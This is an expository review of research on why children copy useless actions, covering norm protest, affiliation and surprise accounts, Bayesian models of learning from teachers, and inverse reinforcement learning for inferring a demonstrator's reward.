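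Children who copied more didn't protest more, though you would expect them to if both behaviours came from the same belief about a rule. The experiment could easily have missed a link, because each group had 15 children and most of them copied nearly every time. Part of the link is clearer in Schmidt and colleagues' data, where there was only one protest in the 20 trials in which a child didn't copy the adult at all.

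A 2016 follow-up from the same group, *Rational over-imitation*, found that preschoolers also consider what materials a useless step would use up when deciding whether to copy it. This fits better with weighing reasons than with copying automatically.

### Copying to belong

Over (2013) sets out the affiliation account, in which children copy because they want to be like the demonstrator or to be liked, as an alternative to theories about learning how objects work. A fair amount of evidence supports it. Keupp and colleagues cite studies in which children copied more from a friendly, responsive adult and less once the adult had left. In another, children who had already found an efficient way to get a reward switched to a longer one after an adult demonstrated it. Children also copy more after watching a scene in which someone is left out of a group.

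*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* compares live and filmed demonstrations. The 94 children, aged five to eight, watched someone do things like tap a box twice before taking out a toy duck. The experimenter told them to get the duck out as quickly as they could. Children who saw a live demonstrator copied the useless action in an average of 2.9 of five tasks, compared with 1.2 for those who saw a video. The difference is hard to explain if the children were copying to learn how a box works, since both groups saw the same actions.

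In the same study, children rated useless actions as sillier if they had copied them. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the children gave their ratings after copying, so perhaps they noticed how silly a tap was while doing it. Even at face value, the result counts against causal confusion but doesn't favour either social explanation, because people follow rules they find silly and also do silly things to fit in.

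The affiliation account explains protest poorly. A child who taps a box to please an adult has no reason to insist that a puppet tap it too, especially when the adult has turned away and is writing. Keupp and colleagues reasonably call it ad hoc to add that children think everyone ought to try to be like the adult, and this addition brings a norm back into the account. They accept that the account can explain why children copied less when the adult asked only for a puzzle piece, since a child who wants to please the adult will pay attention to what the adult wants.

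Two other results are hard to explain if people copy useless actions for social reasons. Among the older children in the live-and-video study, copying fell when the demonstrator made eye contact just before the useless action, although eye contact usually makes people mimic each other more. At Edinburgh Zoo, most visitors copied a stranger who had already walked away, which Whiten and colleagues think social theories can't readily explain.

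A dual-process account is meant to allow for more than one motive. A child starts by copying nearly everything without much thought. Once she realises there is another way to do the task, she begins to choose between them, and factors such as how much she likes the demonstrator start to matter. The main support is the experiment with kind and unkind demonstrators in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. The 2013 puppet experiment also fits fairly well, because copying was somewhat less common on the second turn, after the puppet had shown that the short way worked. But the account mainly covers when children start to choose, and doesn't by itself explain why they would correct someone else.

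### A confident adult is enough

In the daxing experiments, the adult talked to the child and gave the activity a name, both of which could suggest that there was a right way to do it. Schmidt and colleagues removed the name and any normative language, then varied the remaining cues. They tested 64 children around their third birthday, 16 in each of four groups.

In one of the four tasks, a man put a block on a polystyrene board and used a suction head to push it into a gutter. For half the children, he acted as if he knew the objects and had done this before. For the other half, he came across an unfamiliar box, looked puzzled, and seemed to make up the action as he went. The researchers also varied whether he was teaching. He either used the child's name and made eye contact, or was a stranger at another table who never looked at the child. After the child had a turn, the puppet got the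 block into the gutter by tilting the board.

Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the man seemed to know what he was doing, and in 1.13 when he seemed to be improvising. Whether he was teaching made no detectable difference (p = 0.93). The children also copied the man more when he seemed confident, so they might have been objecting to anything that differed from what they had just done. But when Schmidt and colleagues looked only at tasks where the child had copied in full, the protest rates were still 70% when he seemed confident and 42% when he seemed to be improvising.

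This is evidence that children can take an action as a general lesson without an adult addressing them. Teaching may still strengthen the children's conclusion, and Butler (2015) examined whether it does in a follow-up on how firmly children hold such norms.

More surprisingly, 17 of the 32 children who saw the man improvise still objected at least once. The puppet had made deliberate mistakes during the warm-up, which may have led them to expect more. Schmidt and colleagues also consider that three-year-olds may assume by default that norms govern what adults do. In the terms of the refund example, these children would start with a high prior that any feature is binding, so a single demonstration would be enough to convince them.

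In 2016 Schmidt and other colleagues argued for this more strongly. Three-year-olds inferred norms even though the adult had done nothing, in words or behaviour, to indicate one, and they enforced those norms on others. The researchers call the children "promiscuous normativists" (abstract reproduced in a blog post by Bownds, 2016).

Children will enforce rules without an adult example. In two studies with 240 children, Hardecker and Schmidt (2017) had some five- and seven-year-olds invent rules for a game, then had an adult teach the same rules to others. Both age groups enforced the rules whether they had invented them or learned them from an adult. Tomasello (2025), in *Children's developing understanding of social norms*, takes findings like this to suggest that by about five, children understand that a norm can get its force from agreement as well as from adult authority.

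But agreement may not be necessary either. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, prompted 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to invent their own way of playing with a toy while puppets were present. A new puppet then arrived and played with the toy. Children enforced these norms too, even though each had started as one child's idea. It is hard to see what the new puppet had done wrong. Children may turn almost any way of doing things into a rule for everybody, or protest may be a less reliable sign of a rule than it seems.

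### A rule, or just a surprise?

Heyes (2023) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that a three-year-old who tells a puppet "No, it must go in there!" may only be reacting to something unexpected, rather than citing a rule. The child has just seen an object go in one place, and now it goes in another. Unexpected events tend to be unpleasant for people and other animals. She may also have learned that copying adults usually brings approval, and feel that she is about to miss out on it. On this account, she is trying to put things back as they were, and she says "no" and "must" because those words have worked on people before.

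On this view, young children learn which behaviour is common and which is rewarded through the same processes they use to learn about food or toys. Explicit ideas about what people ought to do develop gradually, mostly through conversation. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), by contrast, describe children as eager from early on to acquire norms, apply them and enforce them on others.

Heyes's strongest point is that the children had so little evidence. In the single-action experiments, they saw one person do something once, and nobody expressed approval. A mechanism specialised for detecting norms ought to need more evidence than that. Research on older children and adults also suggests that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one study Heyes describes, children aged four to thirteen heard that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who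 listened to something else, and some said it wasn't allowed.

Heyes can easily explain the self-made rules, since a child who has just played with a toy in one way will be surprised when somebody plays with it in another. Her account also fits the three-year-olds who protested but couldn't say whether the puppet had played correctly, if protest comes before any explicit idea of a rule.

The simplest version of her account makes it harder to explain the experiments that held the puppet's behaviour constant. In the 2015 study, the puppet left out the same action whether or not it had said it would dax, so the omission should have looked equally odd to both groups. Schmidt and colleagues' puppet tilted the same board in every group, yet children objected about twice as often if the man had seemed confident. Heyes can answer that the word "dax" may have led children to expect the useless action,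 and that they may have learned that copying is useful when an adult acts without hesitation. These answers are reasonable, but they assume that the child's expectations depend on the activity and on who is demonstrating it, which makes the account much harder to tell apart from norm learning.

Heyes proposes experiments to test whether children who protest are applying a rule. Researchers could make the puppet's way of doing things as familiar to the children as the adult's. If surprise causes protest, the protests should then fade. Researchers could also reward children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If protest depends on what children have been rewarded for, they should then start objecting to puppets that copy the adult. Heyes predicts that neither change should have much effect if children are applying a rule.

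That last prediction seems too strong. A child who sees the other method used many times, with nobody objecting, has good evidence that the adult's method isn't required, just as a new shop worker does after seeing colleagues skip a step in refunds. So a sensible norm learner would protest less too. The reward experiment has a similar problem, because a child praised for doing the opposite might conclude that the opposite is the rule.

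## A musical toy and a Bayesian model of learning from a teacher

Most of the puzzle-box experiments showed children one way of opening a box, and nobody knew how strongly the children already suspected that a bolt or a tap did nothing, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the routine they should have copied. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, avoided this problem by using a toy whose workings children couldn't guess. They showed each child several sequences of actions and varied which ones made the toy play music. They compare this to watching someone wipe her hands before opening a jar of peanut butter. After seeing this once, you might think wiping helps open the jar, but not after you have also seen her open one without wiping.

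They also built a Bayesian model that calculates the probability of each explanation of the music given a set of demonstrations, so they could compare what preschoolers copied with what the evidence supported.

### What could be making the music?

Each demonstration consisted of three actions (A, B and C), such as squeezing the toy, knocking on it and pulling its handle. The model treats the whole sequence and its endings as possible causes, so if music follows ABC, the cause could be ABC, BC or just C. The model excludes AB, presumably because the music only started after C.

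More than one sequence might work, so each hypothesis is a list of the sequences that do. Suppose a child sees ABC followed by music and then DBC followed by music. The candidates are ABC, DBC, BC and C, which makes 16 possible lists, including the empty one. The model assumes that a sequence on the list always works and that nothing else does. Only 13 lists are consistent with both demonstrations: the 12 that include BC or C, and the one that contains only ABC and DBC.

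The prior has two parameters. The first, *p*, is the probability that any particular two-action sequence works, and a low value means that few sequences do. The second, β, is for the belief that adults waste few steps. When it is above zero, longer sequences are more likely to be causes than shorter ones. For a sequence of *n* actions:

probability that it works = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × e^(−β(*n* − 2)))

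The values *p* = 0.1 and β = 1.4 best fitted the children's behaviour. With these values, the prior probability that a sequence works is 0.31 for three actions, 0.10 for two and 0.03 for one. The prior for a whole list is the product of the probabilities that each sequence on it works and that each sequence left off it doesn't.

The model also needs a choice rule, because the experiment recorded what children did, not what they believed. The simulated child picks a list in proportion to its probability, then performs one of the sequences on it at random. The table gives the resulting probability of performing each sequence.

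| Evidence and prior | ABC | DBC | BC | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and DBC both play music, all lists equally likely at first | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| ABC and DBC both play music, *p* = 0.1 and β = 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| ABC plays music and DBC doesn't, either prior | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the simulated child is most likely to perform BC, which nobody has demonstrated on its own, even though the most probable list, at about 0.41, contains only ABC and DBC. A child who believes that list has to choose between two sequences, so each gets only half of the 0.41. BC gets the full 0.22 from the second most probable list, which contains only BC, plus a share from several less likely lists.

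In the bottom row, DBC ends in both BC and C, so a single failure to play music rules out both as causes. Similarly, if a shop's staff always follow the rules, a single refund without a receipt check shows that the check isn't required.

### Three patterns of evidence

The first experiment tested 81 children with an average age of four and a half. The experimenter told them she hadn't played with the toy yet and didn't know how to make it go. She then performed five sequences of actions, twice each, and acted pleased when music played and disappointed when it didn't. A remote control actually triggered the music. Each child saw one of three patterns and then had a turn with the toy.

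| Pattern | Followed by music | Followed by silence | Copied a full working sequence | Did only BC | Did only C | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC, three times | DEC, EDC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BC | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| C | ABC, ADC, DBC, AEC, EBC | none | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

With the ABC pattern, nothing suggests that A is unnecessary, though it could be. The choice rule gives the full sequence a probability of about 0.78. With the BC pattern, the first action changes each time and the music still plays, so the model splits its probability about evenly between BC and the three full sequences. The children shifted in the same direction, and seven of the 27 who saw the BC pattern left out the first action.

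This counts against automatic causal encoding, which predicts that children would copy three actions whichever pattern they saw. The possibility that some children did BC by chance, because the BC pattern was confusing, can be checked against the C pattern, which had exactly the same sequences but always ended in music. No child who saw the C pattern did BC alone, and eight did C alone. So the children who shortened the routine mostly kept the part that the evidence suggested caused the music.

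The correlation between the model's predictions and the children's choices was high, at 0.93, but the comparison involves only a handful of proportions, and Buchsbaum and colleagues had chosen the two parameters to fit them. The positive value of β means that the children behaved as if the adult's extra steps were probably there for a reason, even though she had said she knew nothing about the toy. They may have noticed that she always did three things and assumed she knew at least that much.

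### The same evidence from someone who knows

In the second experiment, 27 other children saw the BC pattern from an experimenter who said it was her toy and that she would show them how it worked. She told them she would include some things that made it play and some that didn't. Otherwise the demonstrations were almost identical to those in the first experiment.

This time no child did BC alone, compared with seven out of 27 before. Fourteen copied a full working sequence and 13 did something else.

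To predict this, the model needs an assumption about how the demonstrator chose her actions. If she was trying things at random, her choice of ABC reveals nothing about how the toy works, and only the music is evidence. A helpful teacher picks actions that will lead the learner to the right hypothesis. The model therefore makes the probability that she chooses a sequence proportional to the probability that the learner would give the right hypothesis after seeing it. The learner takes this into account.

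The effect is easier to see in a smaller case than the one they modelled. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that BC is enough to produce music and that all of ABC is necessary, and the teacher gives a single demonstration that has to work. If the demonstrator were only experimenting, seeing ABC produce music would leave the child's beliefs unchanged. But if a teacher knows that BC is enough, showing BC would make the child certain of the truth, while showing ABC would leave the child giving it a probability of 0.5, so she shows ABC only one time in three. If all three actions are necessary, she has to show ABC. A child who works this out and sees ABC gives a probability of 0.75 to all three actions being necessary. If the teacher expects the child to reason like this, she shows ABC even less often when BC is enough, and the probability rises to 0.83. Repeating this reasoning raises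 it to 0.88 and on towards certainty.

The correlation between the model and the children was 0.99. This is better evidence for the model than the first correlation because it used the same parameters as in the first experiment, without refitting them to the new data, though it again rests on very few data points.

The experiment is weaker evidence that teaching makes children copy more. The number who copied a full working sequence rose from ten to 14, which could easily be chance. The split between full copies and short ones did change reliably. Buchsbaum, Seiver and colleagues (2012) wrote in a later chapter, *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes*, that almost all the taught children reproduced a complete sequence of three actions, but that is true only if you exclude the 13 who did something else. The comparison group also came from the earlier experiment, so the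 researchers hadn't randomly assigned children to the two kinds of demonstrator.

The "something else" category is large throughout, with 38 of the 108 children across both experiments. Some of these children seemed to be exploring, for example by trying the new sequence BEC, and others made mistakes such as copying a sequence that had failed. The model can't explain either behavior, because its simulated child only performs sequences that might work. Each child also gave only one response, because the toy played and the turn ended as soon as the child performed C. So a 59% to 41% split between two sequences could mean that each child weighs probabilities as the model does, or that each child is quite sure and they disagree.

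### Teaching as choosing examples

The teacher model is a special case of a more general theory, which Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) set out in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. It consists of two equations, in which *d* is the data, meaning the examples, and *h* is a hypothesis:

P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α

P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

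The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the truth. The second is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows the teacher chooses this way. Each equation depends on the other, so the usual method is to start with random examples and alternate between the equations until the answers stop changing, as in the sequence 0.5, 0.75, 0.83 above. The number α controls how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At zero, she picks at random from examples consistent with the truth, and as α grows, she picks the best ones more often. Shafto and colleagues kept it at 1.

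A pedagogical demonstration is an example the teacher picked because it would help the learner. It differs from two kinds of random example. In weak sampling, somebody picks any object at random and tells the learner whether it fits the concept. In strong sampling, somebody picks at random from the objects that do fit. A learner who can assume that the teacher chose the examples to help can learn more from fewer of them.

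One of their tests was a game about finding a hidden rectangle on a board. Eighteen students played the teacher and marked points as inside or outside the rectangle. Allowing for the size of each area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners. Of the outside points, 97% were close to the edge. Other students then guessed a rectangle from two marked points. Those told that a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with both points in the corners. Students who picked the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, didn't do this. To be certain of the rectangle without trusting a teacher, you would need six well-placed points.

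Another test is closer to the musical toy because it varied the examples separately from what people were told about them. Eighty-four people saw three lines of different lengths, all examples of a made-up object called a widget, and rated whether other lines could be widgets too. Some saw examples that a previous participant had picked for teaching, and others saw random ones. Within each group, some were told that a teacher had chosen the examples and others that they were random. People who thought a teacher had chosen the examples accepted a narrower range of lengths, whether or not one had. So a learner who wrongly believes that someone is teaching will draw conclusions that are too strong.

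Even adults don't always follow the theory. In the rectangle game and in a third test about cause and effect, learners who had first played the teacher showed all seven effects the theory predicts, while those who hadn't showed only four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that working out what a teacher would do is demanding, and that having just taught provides a shortcut. This leaves some doubt about whether four-year-olds reason this way or use a simpler rule with similar results, such as "if someone is teaching me, do everything they do".

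### What the teacher left out

Beyond copying, the theory predicts that learners will expect a helpful teacher to include everything they need, and so infer that whatever the teacher leaves out probably isn't there. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this with a toy that lit up, played notes, had a hidden mirror and squeaked when someone pulled a tube. Each of the 85 preschoolers saw either the squeak alone or none of these functions.

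The experimenter told some children she would show them how her toy worked, then pulled the tube to make it squeak. She did the same for others but then stopped, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her discover the squeak, apparently by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. The children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
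|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| An accidental squeak | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison. The children in it got the same eye contact, words and squeak as the taught children, so those things can't explain why the taught children explored less. The lessons differed in that the interrupted teacher had to rush off and might have had more to show.

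In a second experiment, 64 children either had the lesson themselves, overheard another child or their own parent getting it, or watched the experimenter make the toy squeak for her own amusement. Children who had the lesson found 0.50 other functions on average, and those who overheard another child's lesson found 0.75. The averages were higher for children who overheard their parent's lesson (1.31) or watched the experimenter amuse herself (1.00). This makes sense if children assume that a teacher chooses what to show according to what the learner already knows, and that another child knows about as much as they do. But Bonawitz and colleagues couldn't rule out that children also paid less attention to their parent's lesson.

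The taught children reached the wrong conclusion through no fault of their own, because the experimenter knew about the light, the notes and the mirror and deliberately didn't mention them. The same assumption leads a learner to keep a useless step that a teacher included and to overlook a useful one that she left out. How well the assumption works depends on how knowledgeable and thorough the teacher is.

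### When the demonstrators disagree

A teacher's extra step should look less important once somebody else gets the reward without it. In *Selective copying of the majority*, Evans, Laland and colleagues (2017) showed four- to six-year-olds a video of four women taking a sticker out of a transparent box. The useless step was sliding a door open and shut twice beforehand. The table gives the percentage of children, about 50 in each group, who did this step on their first try.

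| Women who did the useless step | Children who did it |
|---|---|
| 4 out of 4 | 86% |
| 3 out of 4 | 41% |
| 1 out of 4 | 14% |
| No video | 16% |

When just one woman left out the step, copying fell by half. But when the women differed only in which of two useful methods they used, 76% of children chose the more popular one, so these children weren't ignoring majorities.

The second and third rows differ. If all that mattered was whether the step was necessary, they should be the same, because a single success without it should have settled the question. The difference can't come from how often children saw the step, because the lone woman performed her method three times, so every child with a divided group saw three demonstrations with the step and three without. The number of people doing it seems to have mattered separately, as it would if the children were also learning what people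 do. Still, of the children who saw three women do the step, only 21% did it on all three of their own tries.

Adults seem to respond to disagreement too. In *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, the number of useless actions people performed depended on the ratio of wasteful to efficient demonstrations they had seen (2:0, 1:1 or 3:1).

When two demonstrators disagree, how much children copy also depends on who the demonstrators are. In one experiment in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, an unkind adult had torn up someone's painting and a kind one had comforted the victim. One of them showed five-year-olds a wasteful way to get a marble out of a box, and the other later did it efficiently. Copying fell after the efficient demonstration in both cases. It fell to the level of children who had seen no demonstration when the unkind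 adult had been the wasteful one, but stayed higher when the kind adult had. Every child had seen the same physical evidence that the extra steps were unnecessary, so a model of which steps get the marble out can't explain the difference unless children think unkind people know less about how the box works.

Averages like these may also combine children who copy differently. *Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority* (2023) tested whether 80 children would copy one competent person or a majority. Each child tended to make the same choice on both trials, with some copying the competent person and others the majority. The findings were similar whether the children were learning how to get a result or learning a norm.

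### Toddlers and monkeys

It is also unclear how early in life, and in which species, learners start to reason about teaching. *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, a preprint by Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025), compares 39 children aged three to five with 21 capuchin monkeys. Both groups watched someone perform two actions that led to a reward. The researchers varied how plausible it was that the first action had helped and how deliberately the demonstrator seemed to act.

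*Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers* (Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum, 2020) tested 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months on a task with two actions, of which only the second released a sticker. The first action was either on the same box or on a separate, unconnected one. One demonstrator did both actions while apparently reading a clipboard, another did them deliberately but ignored the child, and a third made eye contact with the child, said their name and told them to look.

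Children aged three to five performed both actions 67% of the time. They copied the action on the separate box faithfully when the demonstrator was teaching, but were less likely to copy it when she ignored them. A model of a learner who recognises teaching best fitted the children's behaviour. The capuchins' copying also depended on how plausible the action was and on the demonstrator's communicative cues, but the preprint concludes that only children may interpret those cues as teaching. A learner can therefore respond to eye contact without working out why the demonstrator chose those actions, so a difference in copying isn't enough to show that the learner has understood the demonstrator's reasons.

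The toddlers did the first action only 12% of the time, and whether the demonstrator was teaching made no detectable difference. With so little copying, an effect would have been hard to detect. The model of a learner who recognises teaching also fitted the toddlers' behaviour almost as well as the model of one who doesn't, so the results don't establish that toddlers can't recognise teaching. They may find it hard to believe that a result could need two actions. The best-fitting model gave them a prior probability of 0.93 that a single action was enough, whereas older children had no such preference.

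### The rule that isn't in the model

Every hypothesis in the 2011 model is a list of sequences that make the toy play music, so none covers the possibility that knocking first is simply how people play with this toy. Buchsbaum and colleagues were aware of this. They suggest that a repeated action with no obvious physical effect might make children suspect a social purpose, and that manners and rituals could spread this way, but they hadn't tested the idea.

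The gap matters because children separate the two questions. In the puzzle-piece experiment by Keupp and colleagues, children performed a useless action much more often when the adult asked them to "dax" than when she only wanted the piece. The music model would produce the same result for both requests, since the same actions free the piece in both cases.

One way to fill the gap is to add a hypothesis that convention requires the step. This sketch is original to this report, not a published model, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a child sees someone knock on the toy before making it play, and considers three explanations: knocking is necessary for the music (prior 0.3), required by convention (0.2) or incidental (0.5). A person would always knock if it was necessary, 95% of the time if it was a convention, and 10% of the time if it was incidental.

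| What the child has seen | Necessary | Convention | Incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Someone knocks and the toy plays | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| The child skips the knock and the toy still plays | 0 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Another person skips it too | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| A bystander objects to that | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The last row assumes that a bystander would object 50% of the time if there was a convention and 2% of the time if there wasn't.

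When the child finds out that knocking does nothing, the probability that it is a convention more than doubles, because the person still did something unusual and the best explanation, that knocking has an effect, has been ruled out. This would explain why children copy a poke into a hole they can see leads nowhere. It also means the child can't tell whether a step is a convention or incidental just by trying things out, and has to see what other people do and how they react when somebody leaves the step out.

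The choice rule would also need to change to reflect the child's goal. A child who only wants music should drop the knock once it proves unnecessary for that, while one who wants to play properly should keep it as long as it is likely to be a convention. The teacher's aim would matter too, because a teacher would choose different demonstrations to show how the toy works than to show how people play with it. A teacher showing how the toy works should leave out a knock that is only a convention, so a child who misjudges the teacher's aim could still learn the wrong rule.

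It isn't obvious which cues make a convention seem likely. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* predicted that a useless step would look more like a norm if two people performed it together, but three- to six-year-olds copied it just as often when one person did it alone.

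## Inferring a reward from a demonstrator who is showing, not just doing

The children with the musical toy had only a few short sequences of actions to consider, but a drive across town contains thousands of small movements. A learner that copied them all would crash as soon as the traffic changed. It would do better to work out the driver's goals, such as arriving quickly without hitting anyone, and then plan its own movements. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this by looking for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Anything about the drive that doesn't affect the reward is incidental.

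### From a path to a reward

IRL researchers usually describe a task as a set of states, such as squares on a grid, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action, Q(*s*, *a*), is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible.

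The learner also needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. If it assumed that she always took the best action, a single slip would rule out her true reward function. Many versions of IRL therefore use the Boltzmann model, in which she is noisily rational, so better actions are more likely but worse ones are possible:

P(*a* | *s*, *R*) = exp(Q(*s*, *a*) / λ) / Σ exp(Q(*s*, *a*′) / λ)

The sum covers every action available in that state, and λ sets how noisy her choices are. Suppose one route is worth 10 points and another 8. She takes the better one 98% of the time if λ is 0.5, 73% of the time if λ is 2, and 52% of the time if λ is 20, which is almost random.

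A demonstration is a path *j*, which lists the states she passed through and what she did in each. The probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function:

P(*R* | *j*) = P(*j* | *R*) × P(*R*) / Σ P(*j* | *R*′) × P(*R*′)

This is the refund calculation with reward functions in place of shop rules. The main difference is that the model calculates how likely a detour would be under each reward function, so nobody has to supply a base rate for each feature.

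### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified a basic problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the trivial example of a reward that is zero everywhere. Every behaviour is optimal under this reward, so it fits all demonstrations.

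Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit. Label the action the demonstrator takes in each state *a*₁. Her behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every other action *a*, no entry of the following is negative:

(P_*a*₁ − P_*a*)(I − γP_*a*₁)⁻¹ *R*

Here *R* lists the reward in each state, P_*a* is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action *a*, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_*a*₁)⁻¹*R* gives the value of each state if she keeps acting as she has been. The condition therefore means that she can't gain in any state by taking a different action for one step. A reward of zero in every state satisfies it. If a reward function satisfies it, so does the same function doubled, or with 5 added to the reward in every state.

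Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring reward functions under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best by a wide margin. They also preferred small rewards, which tends to leave most states at zero. This amounts to a prior belief that few things matter to the demonstrator. Together, the two preferences give the learner a single answer, which may still be wrong.

The Boltzmann model removes some of the ambiguity. If the reward were zero everywhere, she would act at random, so a path straight to the exit is evidence against that reward. But doubling both the rewards and λ leaves every probability unchanged, which is harmless because she still prefers the same things. The ambiguity is more serious when she walks along the wall and the learner can't tell whether she likes walls or the wall just happened to lead to the exit.

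Seeing the demonstrator act in different environments can help an observer infer her reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved, for a closely related model of noisy behaviour, that an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant by seeing the same reward pursued in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. The proof assumes full knowledge of how the demonstrator behaves, which a few demonstrations don't provide, but varying the environment is still useful in practice. Zandonati and colleagues allow the starting scene's objects, layout and clutter to differ across their robot's few demonstrations, and assume that they all share one intent.

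### Wants and mistakes

Demonstrations in more environments don't help if the learner has no idea how rational the demonstrator is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

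Suppose a colleague checks the receipt at every refund. She might want to check receipts and act on that preference. She might hate checking them but be so incompetent at getting what she wants that she always does what she likes least. Or she might want nothing and check them mechanically. All three explanations predict that she will check the receipt at her next refund, and at any refund she handles in another shop.

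A learner can't rule out the last two explanations just by preferring simpler ones, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, the contrived explanations are very simple, because once you have a program for the behaviour itself, it takes hardly any more code to add "and she wants whatever she does" or "and she wants the opposite". Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which both the reward function and the planner are reversed, so a learner that prefers simplicity still can't tell whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

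They don't fully prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the contrived ones, but they argue plausibly that it would have to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since you could invent one in which the right explanation is a single character. The mirror-image argument needs only this assumption about the language, and it is damaging enough by itself.

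So the learner has to start with some beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, using "normative" in a different sense from a demonstration's normative features. They point out that people often agree about each other's motives, so people must already share such assumptions. One such assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which people's mistakes are random. It goes wrong when mistakes are systematic. A learner using this model would mistake a worker who keeps forgetting the receipt check for one who doesn't care about it.

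### A path chosen for the observer

Standard IRL makes another assumption, which is that the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a demonstrator who wants the observer to learn. She considers each path she could take, works out what an observer would infer from it if he thought she was merely doing the task, and favours the paths that would lead him to the true reward function:

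P_showing(*j* | *R*) = P(*R* | *j*)^α / Σ P(*R* | *j*′)^α

This is the teacher's equation from the musical toy, with paths as the examples and reward functions as the hypotheses. A higher α makes her more likely to choose the best examples.

Ho and colleagues' simplest case is a grid three squares wide and two high. The demonstrator starts in the middle of one row, and the goals X and Y are in the two corners of the other. She can reach either goal in two moves. The outer path goes sideways first, away from the other goal, and the inner path goes straight ahead first, which brings her closer to both goals. The researchers proved that a teacher aiming for X favours the outer path, but gave no numbers, so those in the first two columns below are invented to show the size of the effect.

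| Path | Doer aiming for X | Doer aiming for Y | Observer's belief in X | Teacher of X, α = 1 | Teacher of X, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer, to X | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Inner, to X | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Inner, to Y | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Outer, to Y | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Someone who only wants to reach X has no reason to prefer either path. But a noisy doer aiming for Y is four times as likely to end up at X by mistake on the inner path as on the outer one, so the outer path is better evidence that the goal is X. With α at 10, the teacher takes the outer path about 77% of the time. With α at 1, she prefers it only slightly, and one time in ten she walks to the wrong goal. She makes this error because her reward in the equation depends only on what the observer learns, not on whether she reaches X herself.

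### What people do when they show

Ho and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether people behave like this. In the first, 59 people moved around a larger grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal named on the screen. The others earned a bonus based on how well a partner who didn't know the goal did after seeing their path. For two of the goals, one of the two routes revealed the goal more clearly. People who were showing took that route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

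People who were showing took a swerving path to the third goal, with more than one change of direction, more often than people who were just doing the task (an average of 0.83 trials, against 0.26). The model hadn't predicted this. Ho and colleagues suggest that the demonstrators swerved to signal that they were heading directly for that goal. If so, the model captures only some of people's ideas about what an observer will understand.

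The second experiment is closer to the problem of telling binding features from incidental ones. Fifty-eight people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or carried a two-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. The demonstrators knew which colours were safe, but the observer wouldn't.

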